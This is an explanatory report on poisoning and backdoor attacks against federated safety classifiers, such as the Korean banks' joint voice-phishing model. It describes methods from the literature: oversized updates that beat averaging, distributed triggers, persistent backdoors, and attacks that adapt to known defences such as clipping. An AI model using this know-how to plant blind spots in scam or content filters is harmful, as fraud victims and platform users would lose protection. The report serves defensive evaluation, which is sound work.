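# Poisoning and backdoor threats to safety classifiers trained by federated learning

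## How a safety classifier is trained across many clients, and how it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each participant, called a client, may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. The client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes, called an update. A central server merges the clients' updates into the next shared version of the model. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term and the algorithm that most systems still start from.

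Safety classifiers, the models that label content as harmful or harmless, suit federated learning because the best training data for a scam or hate-speech detector consists of private messages and bank transactions. *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification* (Zampieri, Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2024) reports that offensive-language detectors trained this way on four public English datasets beat the baselines on all four. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) presents FedMod, in which independent servers of the social network Mastodon exchange model parameters directly with similar servers, without a central server. A federated fraud detector is already in daily use in South Korea. *고객 뺏기 경쟁하던 인뱅 3사, ‘보이스피싱’ 앞에선 뭉쳤다* (지, 2026) reports that three competing internet-only banks, KakaoBank, K-Bank and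 Toss Bank, developed a shared voice-phishing model with the country's Financial Security Institute and have run it since July 2026. Since November, other financial companies, including small ones with no fraud model of their own, have been able to query the model for a risk score, so a fault in it would also affect institutions that had no part in training it.

Federated learning keeps each client's data private, so whoever runs the training cannot inspect it. A client can poison the model by training on false labels or by returning model updates that no honest training would have produced, which the server then merges with the rest. For a safety classifier, the danger is a blind spot, a class of harmful content that the model passes as harmless. Blind spots also arise by accident, for instance when a new kind of scam appears that no client has seen.

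### Phones and institutions

Device federation (called cross-device in the research literature) spreads training over a very large number of consumer devices, a few of which take part in each round. Institution federation (cross-silo) spreads it over a few identified organisations, most of which take part in every round. The typical figures below come from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from Google and about two dozen universities and institutes.

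| | Device federation | Institution federation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Commonly a million or more, up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most or all |
| Repeat participation | A client will probably take part only once | A client can take part in every round |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | The server knows each client by name |
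| Reliability | 5% or more drop out during a round | Relatively high |

The number of participants affects how much one hostile participant can achieve. Avent and colleagues judge that an attacker who controls a single client may be insignificant in a federation of phones but could have an enormous impact in a federation of institutions. The Korean banks form a federation of the second kind, with three members.

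### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random sample of the available clients; a phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The sampled clients download the current model and a training program. Each client then runs the program on its own labelled examples in small batches. For every batch, the program calculates how the error would change with each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and adjusts them all slightly to lower the error. After one or more passes through the data, the client subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it now has and sends the difference to the server as its update. The server averages the updates that arrive in time, adds the average to the model and begins the next round with the result.

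McMahan and colleagues named this rule federated averaging. In the form that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, use, with the symbols of the original paper where it has them, the rule is:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here wₜ is the list of the model's parameters at the start of round t, and wₜ₊₁ is the same list after the round. The server samples a fraction C of the K clients each round. Sₜ is the set it draws in round t, and the sum Σ runs over the clients k in that set. Client k holds nₖ training examples, the clients in Sₜ hold n in total, and Δₖ is the update from client k. Each client's weight is nₖ/n, and the weights add up to one.

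For example, three clients might have 100, 300 and 600 labelled messages. Local training changes one parameter by +0.2 at each of the two smaller clients and by −0.4 at the largest. The server weights these changes by each client's share of the messages, so the parameter changes by 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.16, in the same direction as at the largest client.

Every client in a round starts from the same copy of the model because the starting parameters affect whether averaging works. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits. Their average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average did better over the whole dataset than either network alone.

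A model for phones typically needs 500 to 10,000 training rounds over one to ten days. Users never interact with the intermediate versions. Engineers test the finished candidates, choose one and release it in stages, so a planted fault does harm only if it survives the later rounds and those checks. Federated averaging has little built-in resistance to poisoning. All 14 platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues compared offer it, but only three list any protection against poisoning, such as an aggregation rule that discounts outlying updates.

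Updates can reveal something about the data behind them, so many systems add privacy protection. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot inspect any single one. Google uses it when improving Smart Reply and similar features in its Messages app with combined summaries from thousands of phones. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record or one client can change the distribution of results. Training systems usually achieve it by shrinking large updates and adding random noise.

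### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. McMahan and colleagues thought federated learning was best suited to tasks where ordinary use supplies these labels. When a keyboard predicts the next word, for example, the word the user types is the label. Ordinary use doesn't label text as harmful or harmless, so a person or an automated system has to judge it.

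Some training labels come from users. Google invites people who receive a suspected scam in Messages to tap "Report spam" or "Report not spam". Its help page on the filter does not mention federated training, but a federated spam filter would most likely learn from these taps. Moderators also supply labels, but only a limited number. The people who run Mastodon servers are often volunteers, and Zia and colleagues assumed that one could label 128 posts for a task, in eight batches of 16. Authors sometimes label their own material, for example by attaching a content warning to a post or declaring an account to be a bot.

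Labelling posts automatically takes less work than collecting administrators' judgements. Zia and colleagues had no such judgements for their 219,577 Mastodon posts, so they used Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity and related attributes, and counted a post as harmful if any score exceeded 0.5. They acknowledged that labels from real administrators would have been preferable, since administrators differ in what they consider harmful, while Perspective API applies the same definition everywhere.

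Zia and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing a random quarter of the training labels and retraining each server's harmful-content model separately, before any federation. The macro-F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms and counts both classes equally, fell by 12.69% on average. The experiment imitated careless labelling, with errors in both directions and on all kinds of posts. An attacker would have no reason to spread errors so evenly. Wrong labels confined to one kind of content can reduce accuracy mostly on that content and leave the average score almost unchanged.

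In a data centre, an engineer who distrusts the labels can read a few hundred examples to check them. The server in a federation receives a list of numbers instead of messages and labels. For the language model in FedMod, the list has 172 million numbers, and nobody can tell from it whether a particular scam was labelled "harmless". Avent and colleagues point out that the established methods for cleaning poisoned data generally need the clients' data or similar data.

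Comparing clients with one another is of limited help because their data is uneven, or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that its content or labels differ from client to client. Perspective API marked 7.48% of all the Mastodon posts as harmful, but 19.43% of those on the server with the highest share. Self-declared bots wrote 19.38% of all posts, but 45.65% of those on one server. An honest server with such unusual content will send an unusual update. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, conclude that uneven data gives attackers more to exploit and undermines the defences. A moderator with unusual standards poses a similar difficulty, since honest disagreement about what counts as harmful can produce the same labels as sabotage.

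### What an attacker may want

The crudest attacks aim to make the classifier so inaccurate that its owner has to withdraw it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, calls this availability poisoning. Early research on spam filters studied attacks of this kind. They made the filter flag legitimate mail, and a filter that does this often enough is useless even if it still catches spam.

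A narrower aim is to create a targeted blind spot, so that the model passes one class of harmful content, such as the messages of a single scam campaign, but otherwise works normally. The closest match in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning, which targets all inputs that share certain characteristics. They call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against and cite an impossibility result for the subpopulation case.

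In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a wrong answer when the input has a chosen feature. The model then labels scams with that feature harmless but classifies other scams correctly. In the standard demonstrations with images, the feature is a small patch that the attacker adds to a picture. The feature can also occur naturally, in which case nobody has to alter the input. Avent and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies all green cars as birds. If the attack targets a scam campaign with a distinctive subject, the result could reasonably be called either a blind spot or a backdoor.

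The literature does not use these words consistently. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as synonyms, while Vassilev and colleagues separate them. The distinction is useful for testing a safety classifier. Testers can find a blind spot by measuring the model on many kinds of harmful content, one kind at a time, but the same measurements can miss a backdoor completely if none of the test messages has the feature that triggers it.

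Attackers have pursued such aims against real filters, though the documented cases concern centrally trained systems. According to Vassilev and colleagues, there were several large-scale efforts around 2016 to poison Gmail's spam classifier, in which attackers sent millions of emails so that other malicious mail would get through undetected. The filter was vulnerable because it kept learning from newly received mail. A federated classifier that retrains on fresh user reports is vulnerable in the same way, and its operator can inspect less of the training data.

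### False data and altered updates

An attacker can poison the shared model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies false examples or labels, and the client's software trains on them as it normally would. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client and changes the update before the client sends it.

Where user reports serve as labels, an attacker may need only ordinary accounts and false reports to poison the data. Altering updates requires taking over the app, the device or, in a federation of institutions, a member's training system. Avent and colleagues therefore expect that many more clients could supply false data than could send altered updates.

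Altering updates directly is more powerful than falsifying training data. A client's false data affects the model only through the client's update, so every data-poisoning attack is also a possible model-poisoning attack, while the reverse may not hold. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger but knew of no formal proof. One reason to think so is that the averaging formula fixes the weight of each update but doesn't limit its size. Honest training on false labels produces an update of fairly ordinary size, whereas a client under an attacker's control can send any update, however large. Clipping, which shrinks oversized updates to a fixed maximum length, is partly meant to close this gap.

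Averaging gives some protection against false data. If ten phones in a round of 1,000 train on false labels and all the phones hold equal amounts of data, those ten have 1% of the weight. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence (2026)*, a review of the field, cites quantitative work in which mislabelled data was largely ineffective because the honest updates diluted it. The protection is weaker when there are few clients, since one bank among three equal ones has a third of the weight. It also depends on honest clients having examples that counteract the false labels, which they will have for common scams but may lack for a rare one.

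An attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the clients to do general damage, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and most backdoors fade if the hostile clients do not take part regularly. Chen and colleagues repeated well-known attacks on images, text and tables under more realistic conditions and found that tests under idealised conditions often overstate the risk. Several attacks that had looked reliable lost their effect or noticeably harmed the model's ordinary performance, which would make them easier to detect.

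### What an overall score conceals

A false negative is a harmful item that the classifier labels as harmless. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, so every false negative lowers recall. Attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen answer. When the targets are scams and the chosen answer is "harmless", the attack success rate is the false-negative rate on those scams.

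An attack success rate means little unless it is compared with the miss rate of an unpoisoned detector. An unpoisoned detector with 95% recall already misses 5% of scams, so an attack success rate of 5% is no evidence of an attack. The rate can also rise and fall from round to round. Chen and colleagues argue that its value after the last round is not enough to judge an attack, and that evaluators should also measure how stable the effect is and how much the attack reduces ordinary accuracy.

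Suppose a detector catches 9,500 of 10,000 scam messages, a recall of 95%. Fifty of the 10,000 belong to one campaign. After poisoning, the detector misses all 50, an attack success rate of 100%, and performs as before on the other 9,950. If it previously caught the campaign's messages at the general rate, it now catches 47 or 48 fewer messages, and recall falls to about 94.5%.

A drop of half a percentage point in recall is unlikely to alarm anyone, and statistically it should not, because recall measured on two separate samples of 10,000 scams can easily differ by 0.6 points through chance alone. Accuracy over all traffic changes even less. If the 10,000 scams are among a million messages, about 50 additional errors lower it by 0.005 points. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal general damage to a model, but Avent and colleagues warn that even accuracy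 broken down by client may not be enough to detect a backdoor.

The published result for the Korean voice-phishing model does not settle the matter either. 지 reports the Financial Security Institute's figure, a detection precision up to 205% higher than that of the individual banks' models. Precision, in the technical sense, is the share of flagged transactions that really are fraud. It does not directly measure missed fraud, so a detector that lets one small campaign through can keep almost the same precision as before.

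## Establish who trains the model and how many could be hostile

One hostile client matters far more in a federation of a few banks than in one of a million phones. Before reading any test results, an evaluator therefore needs to know who may join the federation, how the operator checks a client's identity, who labels the examples, how many clients take part in a round, and what the server can see of each update. Operators publish only some of this information.

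### South Korea's joint voice-phishing model

The Financial Security Institute, a nonprofit funded by financial companies' membership fees, runs the Korean project. Six banks were taking part in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *6 banks to integrate AI systems into joint model*, but the finished model has only three members. An attacker would have to work through a member bank, its customers or the institute itself, because nobody can join such a federation by installing an app or opening an account.

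Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute and Three Internet-Only Banks Join Forces* describes the gain of up to 205% as one in detection accuracy, while 지 describes it as one in precision. Precision is more likely. Neither measure can exceed 100%, so a score that rose by 205%, to 3.05 times its earlier value, must have started below 33%. Accuracy can hardly be that low when nearly all transactions are legitimate, but precision often is, which here means that more than two of every three alerts were false. The other comparisons showed smaller gains, since 205% was the maximum, and neither article gives a figure for missed fraud.

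The three banks run the joint model beside their own AI models and fraud detection systems, so a scam that the joint model misses may still set off a bank's own detector. Small companies that only query the joint model have no such second check. About 130 financial companies have access to ASAP, the anti-phishing platform that now carries the model, according to the Financial Services Commission's *AI-based Anti-phising Sharing and Analysis Platform (ASAP) Launched* (2025). Each risk score comes with the main factors behind it and their contributions. In an interview for *내달 인뱅3사 AI모델 탑재로 보이스피싱 방지 플랫폼 진화* (정, 2026), the head of the institute's AI security research advised other companies to use the model only as a reference, since it was built from the transactions of three internet-only banks.

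The Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over joint meeting on anti-voice phishing measures* (2026) estimates that the ASAP platform helped prevent scams worth about 66.36 billion won between October 2025 and July 2026. That estimate is not evidence about the joint model, which reached the platform on 9 November 2026.

The banks have not made public how they label their transactions. 지 reports that the three banks together confirmed 1,576 voice-phishing frauds in 2024, 2,690 in 2025 and 1,901 in the first half of 2026. If confirmed cases serve as the fraud examples, each bank had about 900 on average in 2025, and mislabeling a hundred would affect more than a tenth of one bank's examples. Labels can also be wrong without an attacker, because a bank that counts every unreported transfer as legitimate will mislabel frauds that victims never reported.

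The research behind the project suggests a model made of decision trees instead of a neural network. *Privacy-Preserving Financial Fraud Detection*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists ongoing work with the three banks on a "similarity-based" variant of a method called FedXGBBagging. In the basic method, as Park, Ko and colleagues (2025) use it in *Federated Gradient Boosting for Financial Fraud Detection*, each bank trains its own trees and the server joins them into one large model. The server then has no parameter changes to average, so defences that shorten or average lists of numbers would need adapting.

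Park and colleagues compared four federated tree methods on a private dataset from the institute and a public banking dataset. FedXGBBagging performed best throughout. The methods were generally vulnerable when banks held very different amounts of data, performance became unstable when banks joined or dropped out, and detection was weak for localised fraud such as card skimming at cash machines. A federated model can therefore miss fraud that only one bank sees, even when every member is honest. It is unclear whether the model in daily use is the one from these papers.

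No account of the joint model up to December 2026 mentions a safeguard against poisoning, such as a limit on one bank's influence or a test for backdoors. 방 (2026), in *금융권, 안전한 보안위해 외부 데이터와 코드 검증 꼭 해야*, reports that the institute's research head urged financial companies to verify external data, models and code. That was general advice at a seminar for security officers, and it does not establish that the institute checks what the member banks send. The institute may have defences that it prefers not to describe, so an evaluator would have to ask about them.

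### Google Messages

Google Messages uses federated learning to improve Smart Reply and other suggestions based on how people use the app. According to Google, any phone can contribute while the "Help improve Messages" setting, which is on by default, is enabled. Because of secure aggregation, Google could not identify a hostile phone's update, even if it were very unusual.

Google documents spam and scam detection separately. Models on the phone look for known spam patterns, and the app sends any web address in a message to Google for checking. Google may also briefly process unencrypted messages and use signals from them to improve its spam models. *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a newer feature that checks conversations with strangers for scams that develop over several messages. This processing stays on the phone, but if the user reports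 a conversation, Google and the phone carriers receive the sender's details and recent messages. Google told The Stack that only messages users flag as scams go to its servers for training.

So Google collects the reported messages centrally. Its statements do not rule out some federated training of the scam detector, but they give no reason to assume it. On this evidence, an attacker would poison the detector by submitting false reports, which Google can read.

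| | Korean joint model | Google Messages suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Three named banks | Phones with the setting on |
| Identity checks | Known institutions; technical checks not published | Not published |
| Source of labels | Not published | People's use of the app |
| Clients per round | Not published, at most three | Thousands of phones in each combined summary |
| What the server sees | Each bank's training results; no mention of secure aggregation | Only combined summaries |
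| Published poisoning safeguard | None | None on the help page |

Even less is public about other systems. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), a review, mentions work by Google Cloud with SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and a system from the company Lucinity for training financial-crime detectors, but it does not establish that either is in use. Content moderation has research prototypes such as FedMod. Only the Korean model is both a safety classifier and demonstrably in daily use.

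### What share of phones an attacker could control

No operator has published a count of hostile clients. The best-known estimates come from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It objected that papers on poisoning assumed unrealistic attackers. Earlier studies of general sabotage had made 20 to 50% of the clients hostile, in federations of 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which uses federated learning for next-word prediction, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to make a quarter of them hostile.

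Shejwalkar and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can alter updates or only supply false data, whether they can see the current model, and whether they poison once or keep adapting. Of the eight combinations they consider two realistic:

- An attacker without access to the model prepares false data once, before training starts.
- An attacker who has broken into devices reads the model whenever the server selects one of them, and alters updates from round to round.

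They dismiss the other combinations. They argue that an attacker who controls a device can see the model it downloads, and that an attacker who can see the model has no reason to settle for a weaker attack. An attacker who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to. I would not rely on that last argument for a spam filter that its operator keeps retraining, because users can see which messages get through after each release.

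For phones, they estimate that an attacker could realistically use at most 0.1% of clients to supply false data and 0.01% to send altered updates. The second limit is lower because of the cost of breaking into devices. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and remove their protections, rent a network of phones that someone else has already infected, or compromise a popular app. The attacker must then evade anti-malware checks and keep the malicious code working as the target app changes. They argue that anyone able to do all this could earn more by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

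The ceilings are expert judgements that Shejwalkar and colleagues took from surveys and from discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop in 2020. Google's staff know production systems better than most academics do, but the company has an interest in a reassuring answer.

The cost of controlling a given percentage of phones also depends on the size of the federation. At $25 a phone, 0.01% of Gboard's billion installations would cost $2.5 million in hardware. In a federation of a million phones, the same share is 100 phones, or $2,500, and even 0.1% would cost only $25,000. The labour of breaking into the phones is an additional cost, but it does not scale in proportion to their number. A smaller operator should therefore start from the number of devices an attacker could plausibly obtain and calculate the percentage from that.

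The argument that attackers could make more money from other crimes is also weaker for scam detectors. A voice-phishing gang already commits bank fraud and would profit from a filter that passes its messages. It still has easier options than poisoning, most obviously rewording its messages until they pass.

### What the low estimates do and do not imply

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their ceilings on three simulated phone federations. One trained a model to recognise handwritten characters using data from 34,000 clients, another trained one to classify small photographs from 1,000 clients, and the third trained one to classify shopping records from 5,000. The server sampled 25 or 50 clients each round. All the attacks were untargeted, meaning they were designed to lower accuracy on all inputs.

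When the server used plain averaging and 0.1% of clients trained on false data, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on the photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on the shopping records. Altered updates from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy more, to 82.9% on the photographs and 76.4% on the shopping records. The paper's results for the handwritten characters are inconsistent. The losses are 2 points from false data and 10 from altered updates in the introduction, but about 5 and 2 in the detailed results. When the server used any of three simple defences, the loss at these shares of hostile clients was at most one point on all three tasks.

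Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. That seems generous, since averaging lost nine points on shopping records when one client in ten thousand was hostile. Their finding did correct the common claim that a single hostile client can stop averaging from producing a usable model. When 0.01% of the clients in a large federation are hostile, most rounds include none of them, and training recovers during those rounds.

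For safety classifiers, the study's larger limitation is its focus on untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues preferred these because a small loss of overall accuracy affects every user and can go unnoticed for a long time. An operator who has only ever seen 80% accuracy does not know that 85% was possible. A scammer, however, wants one campaign to get through and has no use for a general loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even when the server uses state-of-the-art defences, although the same technique does not reduce overall accuracy. Their estimates of how many phones an attacker can control therefore apply to scam filters, but their conclusion that so few phones do little harm does not.

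### Fake clients and device checks

All these percentages depend on the operator keeping out fake clients, which are programs or accounts that pose as separate phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume adequate protection against them, and add that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning.

*MPAF* (2022) instead assumes that an attacker can inject many fake clients. It argues that this is easier than compromising genuine ones, because breaking into a stranger's phone means getting past anti-malware software and then staying hidden, whereas one computer can imitate many phones that the attacker fully controls. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) makes the same comparison in general terms, arguing that creating a fake client usually costs far less than compromising a genuine one. A hybrid attack, in which a few compromised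 devices support a large number of fakes, costs only slightly more than one with fakes alone. Neither paper shows that fake clients could enter a particular production system, but they do show that the 0.1% ceiling is not fixed and depends on how hard the operator makes it to enrol.

The usual barrier is device attestation, in which the phone's operating system or hardware confirms to the server that the app is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the device. SafetyNet, the Android service that Shejwalkar and colleagues cite, did this in 2021. Where attestation works, the attacker has to buy or break into a real phone instead of imitating one. An evaluator can therefore treat attestation as a cost to the attacker and ask how much one accepted client costs, how many an attacker can enrol in a month, and whether the operator would notice a sudden increase.

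Attestation does not prevent false labels, because an attacker can still submit them from a genuine phone running the genuine app. For a filter that learns from reports, the cost of an account therefore matters as much as the cost of a phone.

### From hostile clients to hostile rounds

Take a million phones, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are hostile, and a server that samples 1,000 phones at random each round. If h is the hostile share and m the number of clients sampled, the average number of hostile clients in a round is

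m × h = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − h)ᵐ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The same formulas apply to other shares. The table assumes that all clients hold equal amounts of data.

| Federation | Hostile clients | Average number in a round | Chance of at least one | Average share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million phones, 1,000 per round | 100 (0.01%) | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
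| A million phones, 1,000 per round | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| A million phones, 1,000 per round | 10,000 (1%) | 10 | Over 99.9% | 1% |
| Three banks, all in every round | 1 (33%) | 1 | 100% | 33% |

If the server accepts updates of any size, the main measure of risk is the chance that a round includes at least one hostile client, because one very large update can outweigh a thousand honest ones. If 0.01% of clients are hostile and each round samples a thousand, about 48 rounds out of 500 would include at least one. If the server clips updates, a single hostile client has little more influence than an honest one, so the hostile clients' share of the weight is a better measure.

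Hostile phones as a group take part far more regularly than any one of them does. If the federation contains 1,000 hostile phones, the chance that five rounds in a row include none of them is less than 1%. Yet each phone has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection per round, so most of the hostile phones never take part over 500 rounds. Tracking each client's past behaviour would therefore catch little, even if the server could recognise returning phones.

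An attacker can train on more data than other clients, which breaks the assumption that all clients have equal data. Federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples, so a client in a round of 1,000 that trains on 100 times as many as each of the others has a weight of 100/1,099, or 9.1%, instead of 0.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat 100 times the average as the practical maximum for false data, and they found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was a simple and highly effective defence against untargeted false-data attacks. An operator that weights by data volume should either impose such a limit or measure the hostile share in examples instead of phones.

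### When the clients are banks

If three banks are weighted equally, one compromised bank supplies a third of each round's combined update. The Korean banks' actual weights are unknown. If the institute weights them by how much data they hold, the largest bank could have well over a third of the weight.

Any reassurance has to come from how hard it is to compromise a bank. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that altered updates are not a practical threat in such federations, because the banks are bound by contract and professionals maintain their software. An attacker would have to break in and stay inside throughout training, or a member would have to risk a breach of contract and criminal liability. They distinguish such an attack from large data thefts, which are quick and change nothing in the victim's systems.

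Recent events in South Korea weaken the argument somewhat. 김 (2026), in *AI 해킹 먹잇감 된 은행권…금융당국도 보안 대응 '비상'*, reports a series of data leaks at Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and Busan banks, while attackers are using AI to automate the search for weaknesses. None of these banks belongs to the joint model, and a data leak does not mean that an attacker controls a training system. But the leaks show that professional maintenance does not guarantee security, and an estimate from 2021 could not account for automated attacks.

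False data from a bank's customers is a milder problem. If three banks hold equal amounts of data and 1% of the training examples at one bank are false, with none false at the other two, the false examples make up a third of a percent of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that untargeted attacks of this kind had no effect on institution federations, whether the hostile customers were spread across the institutions or concentrated in a few. However, they simulated 50 institutions, and they attribute the result in the concentrated case to the large number of honest ones. If one of only three banks has a serious problem with its labels, the other two dilute it much less.

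The institute is working on joint models for other groups of companies with similar transaction data, such as commercial banks and card companies. A larger membership would make a compromise more likely but reduce each compromised member's influence. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year. With three members, the chance that at least one is compromised is 5.9%, and that member holds a third of the weight. With ten members, the chance rises to 18.3%, but each member's weight falls to a tenth. The institute would therefore need to expand its checks on individual contributions as membership grows.

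This calculation does not cover the institute. The institute provides the federated learning technology and runs the finished model for the companies that query it, so an attacker who controlled it could replace the model without poisoning any updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the same point about insiders at an app company, who could probably also take over the server. No rule for combining updates protects against that, so the member banks would need their own way to check that the model they receive is the one they trained.

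## Weigh the published record of federated backdoor attacks

Knowing how many clients an attacker could control helps little without knowing what that many clients can do, and published results conflict. In one well-known experiment, eight hostile clients among more than 80,000 planted a working backdoor. In another, attacks weakened once fewer than one client in a hundred was hostile. Much of the conflict comes from differences in whether the server limits the size of updates, how often hostile clients take part, and whether honest clients hold examples that correct the planted behaviour.

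### Dilution, and how an oversized update overcomes it

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, first tried the obvious method, in which a hostile client trains on backdoored examples and sends the result like any other update. It failed against federated averaging because honest updates diluted the planted change, and honest training in later rounds erased most of what got through. The server would have to select the attacker often, and even then the backdoor would take hold very slowly.

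An attacker can overcome the dilution from averaging by enlarging its update. In a round of 100 equally weighted clients, making the update 100 times as long offsets its weight of one hundredth, so the planted change arrives at full strength. Honest updates do little to counteract it late in training. By then the model has learned what the clients' data have in common, so the remaining honest updates reflect peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out when averaged.

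The researchers tested the attack on an image classifier with 100 clients, ten per round, and on a next-word predictor with 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round. A single oversized update in one round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without changing ordinary accuracy. Submitting updates trained on false data, without enlarging them, did not have this effect.

They also varied the share of hostile clients and averaged the attack's success rate over 100 rounds. On images, an attacker who altered updates from 1% of the clients did as well as one who supplied false data through 20%. On word prediction, altering updates from eight clients (0.01%) was enough for an average success rate of 50%. The paper gives two figures for the number of clients needed with false data, 400 in the introduction and about 2,000 (2.5%) in the results. By either figure, altering updates required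 at least 50 times fewer clients.

A share of 0.01% is the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues later proposed for altered updates from phones, so their estimate does not rule out this attack. The eight clients needed to take part only rarely. With 100 of 83,293 clients in each round, the server would select one of the eight about once every 100 rounds (100 × 100 × 8 / 83,293 ≈ 0.96). The average could reach 50% only because the backdoor outlasted the round that introduced it.

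Backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared because honest updates were still large enough to overwrite them, while those planted near the end tended to stay. Backdoors that resembled the honest clients' data also faded sooner, although even a poor one in the word predictor kept working for more than 20 rounds.

The image test favoured the attacker in two ways. Only hostile clients held pictures with the chosen feature, so no honest client could correct the model. The researchers also measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs. A success rate near 100% on three pictures is weak evidence of how well the attack would work in a scam campaign whose messages vary.

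### Honest examples and a limit on size

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), at Google and Cornell University, changed the first of those conditions in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* by letting honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the attacker's target. Their data came from 3,383 people who had each written about 100 digits, and the server sampled 30 of these people per round. The hostile clients tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The target was therefore a class of natural inputs with no added trigger, as it would be in an attack that creates a blind spot in a scam filter.

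Without a defence, the attack's success depended mainly on the share of clients that were hostile. The researchers compared shares of 3.3% (an average of one hostile client per round) and 0.33% (one every ten rounds), and concluded that the attack weakens below about 1%. The attack also became harder as the number of targeted writers grew, because the attacker had more varied handwriting to cover and honest clients had more correct examples to repair the damage.

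Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 only weakened the attack, and adding a little random noise weakened it further. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro repeated the experiment in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020). Without a defense, their backdoor succeeded about 88% of the time after 300 rounds. A limit of 5 with mild noise reduced that to 16%, but the noise was too weak to give the participants reasonable privacy.

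Sun and colleagues' result is more convincing because they assumed that the attacker knew the limit and stayed within it. They acknowledged that a better attack might exist within the same limit, particularly one spread over several rounds, and that they had no method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded in *Attack of the Tails* with backdoors that use rare inputs, because honest clients have few correct examples of them.

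The findings of the 2018 and 2019 studies are closer than their titles suggest. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues clipped updates in rounds of 1,000 clients, their attack needed about 50 hostile clients (5%) to remain effective, rather than one. The results differ mainly in how much clipping reduced accuracy. Sun and colleagues lost almost no accuracy on handwritten digits, but any limit tight enough to stop the backdoor in the word predictor also made its predictions much worse. An operator can check how much accuracy clipping would lose in a particular classifier by measuring the length of honest updates and the accuracy at several limits, without running any attack.

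### What later attacks require

Later work tried to make the same hostile clients more effective. In 2020 Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). Several hostile clients each train on one piece of a trigger, and the shared model then responds to the complete trigger. The attacker has to control several clients and assign the pieces in advance. In the original image experiments with repeated poisoning, all the hostile clients took part in every poisoned round. An attacker can't arrange this if the server samples clients at random.

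A second line of work tries to make backdoors last after the attacker leaves. The best-known examples are Neurotoxin (2022), which concentrates its changes in parameters that honest clients seldom alter, and Chameleon (2023). Both require control of the training process on the hostile devices, so false reports from ordinary accounts would not be enough. A survey of distributed backdoors by Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, lists one attack that kept a success rate of 57.8% to 99.5% on three image datasets after 120 rounds of honest training, but it used 14 hostile clients. Another kept a rate of 86.7% after 100 rounds, in the best of three runs.

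Other attackers adapt to a defence they know. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works using δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average hostile one. Defences that remove or limit outlying updates work well when δ is large, while those that retrain the shared model on a small trusted dataset work well when δ is small, because a faint backdoor is easy to overwrite. Any one defence leaves a range of δ in which a backdoor is too close to normal to filter out or too strong to overwrite. The researchers broke 13 defences by aiming for that range, using at most four hostile clients out of 20 and in some cases one.

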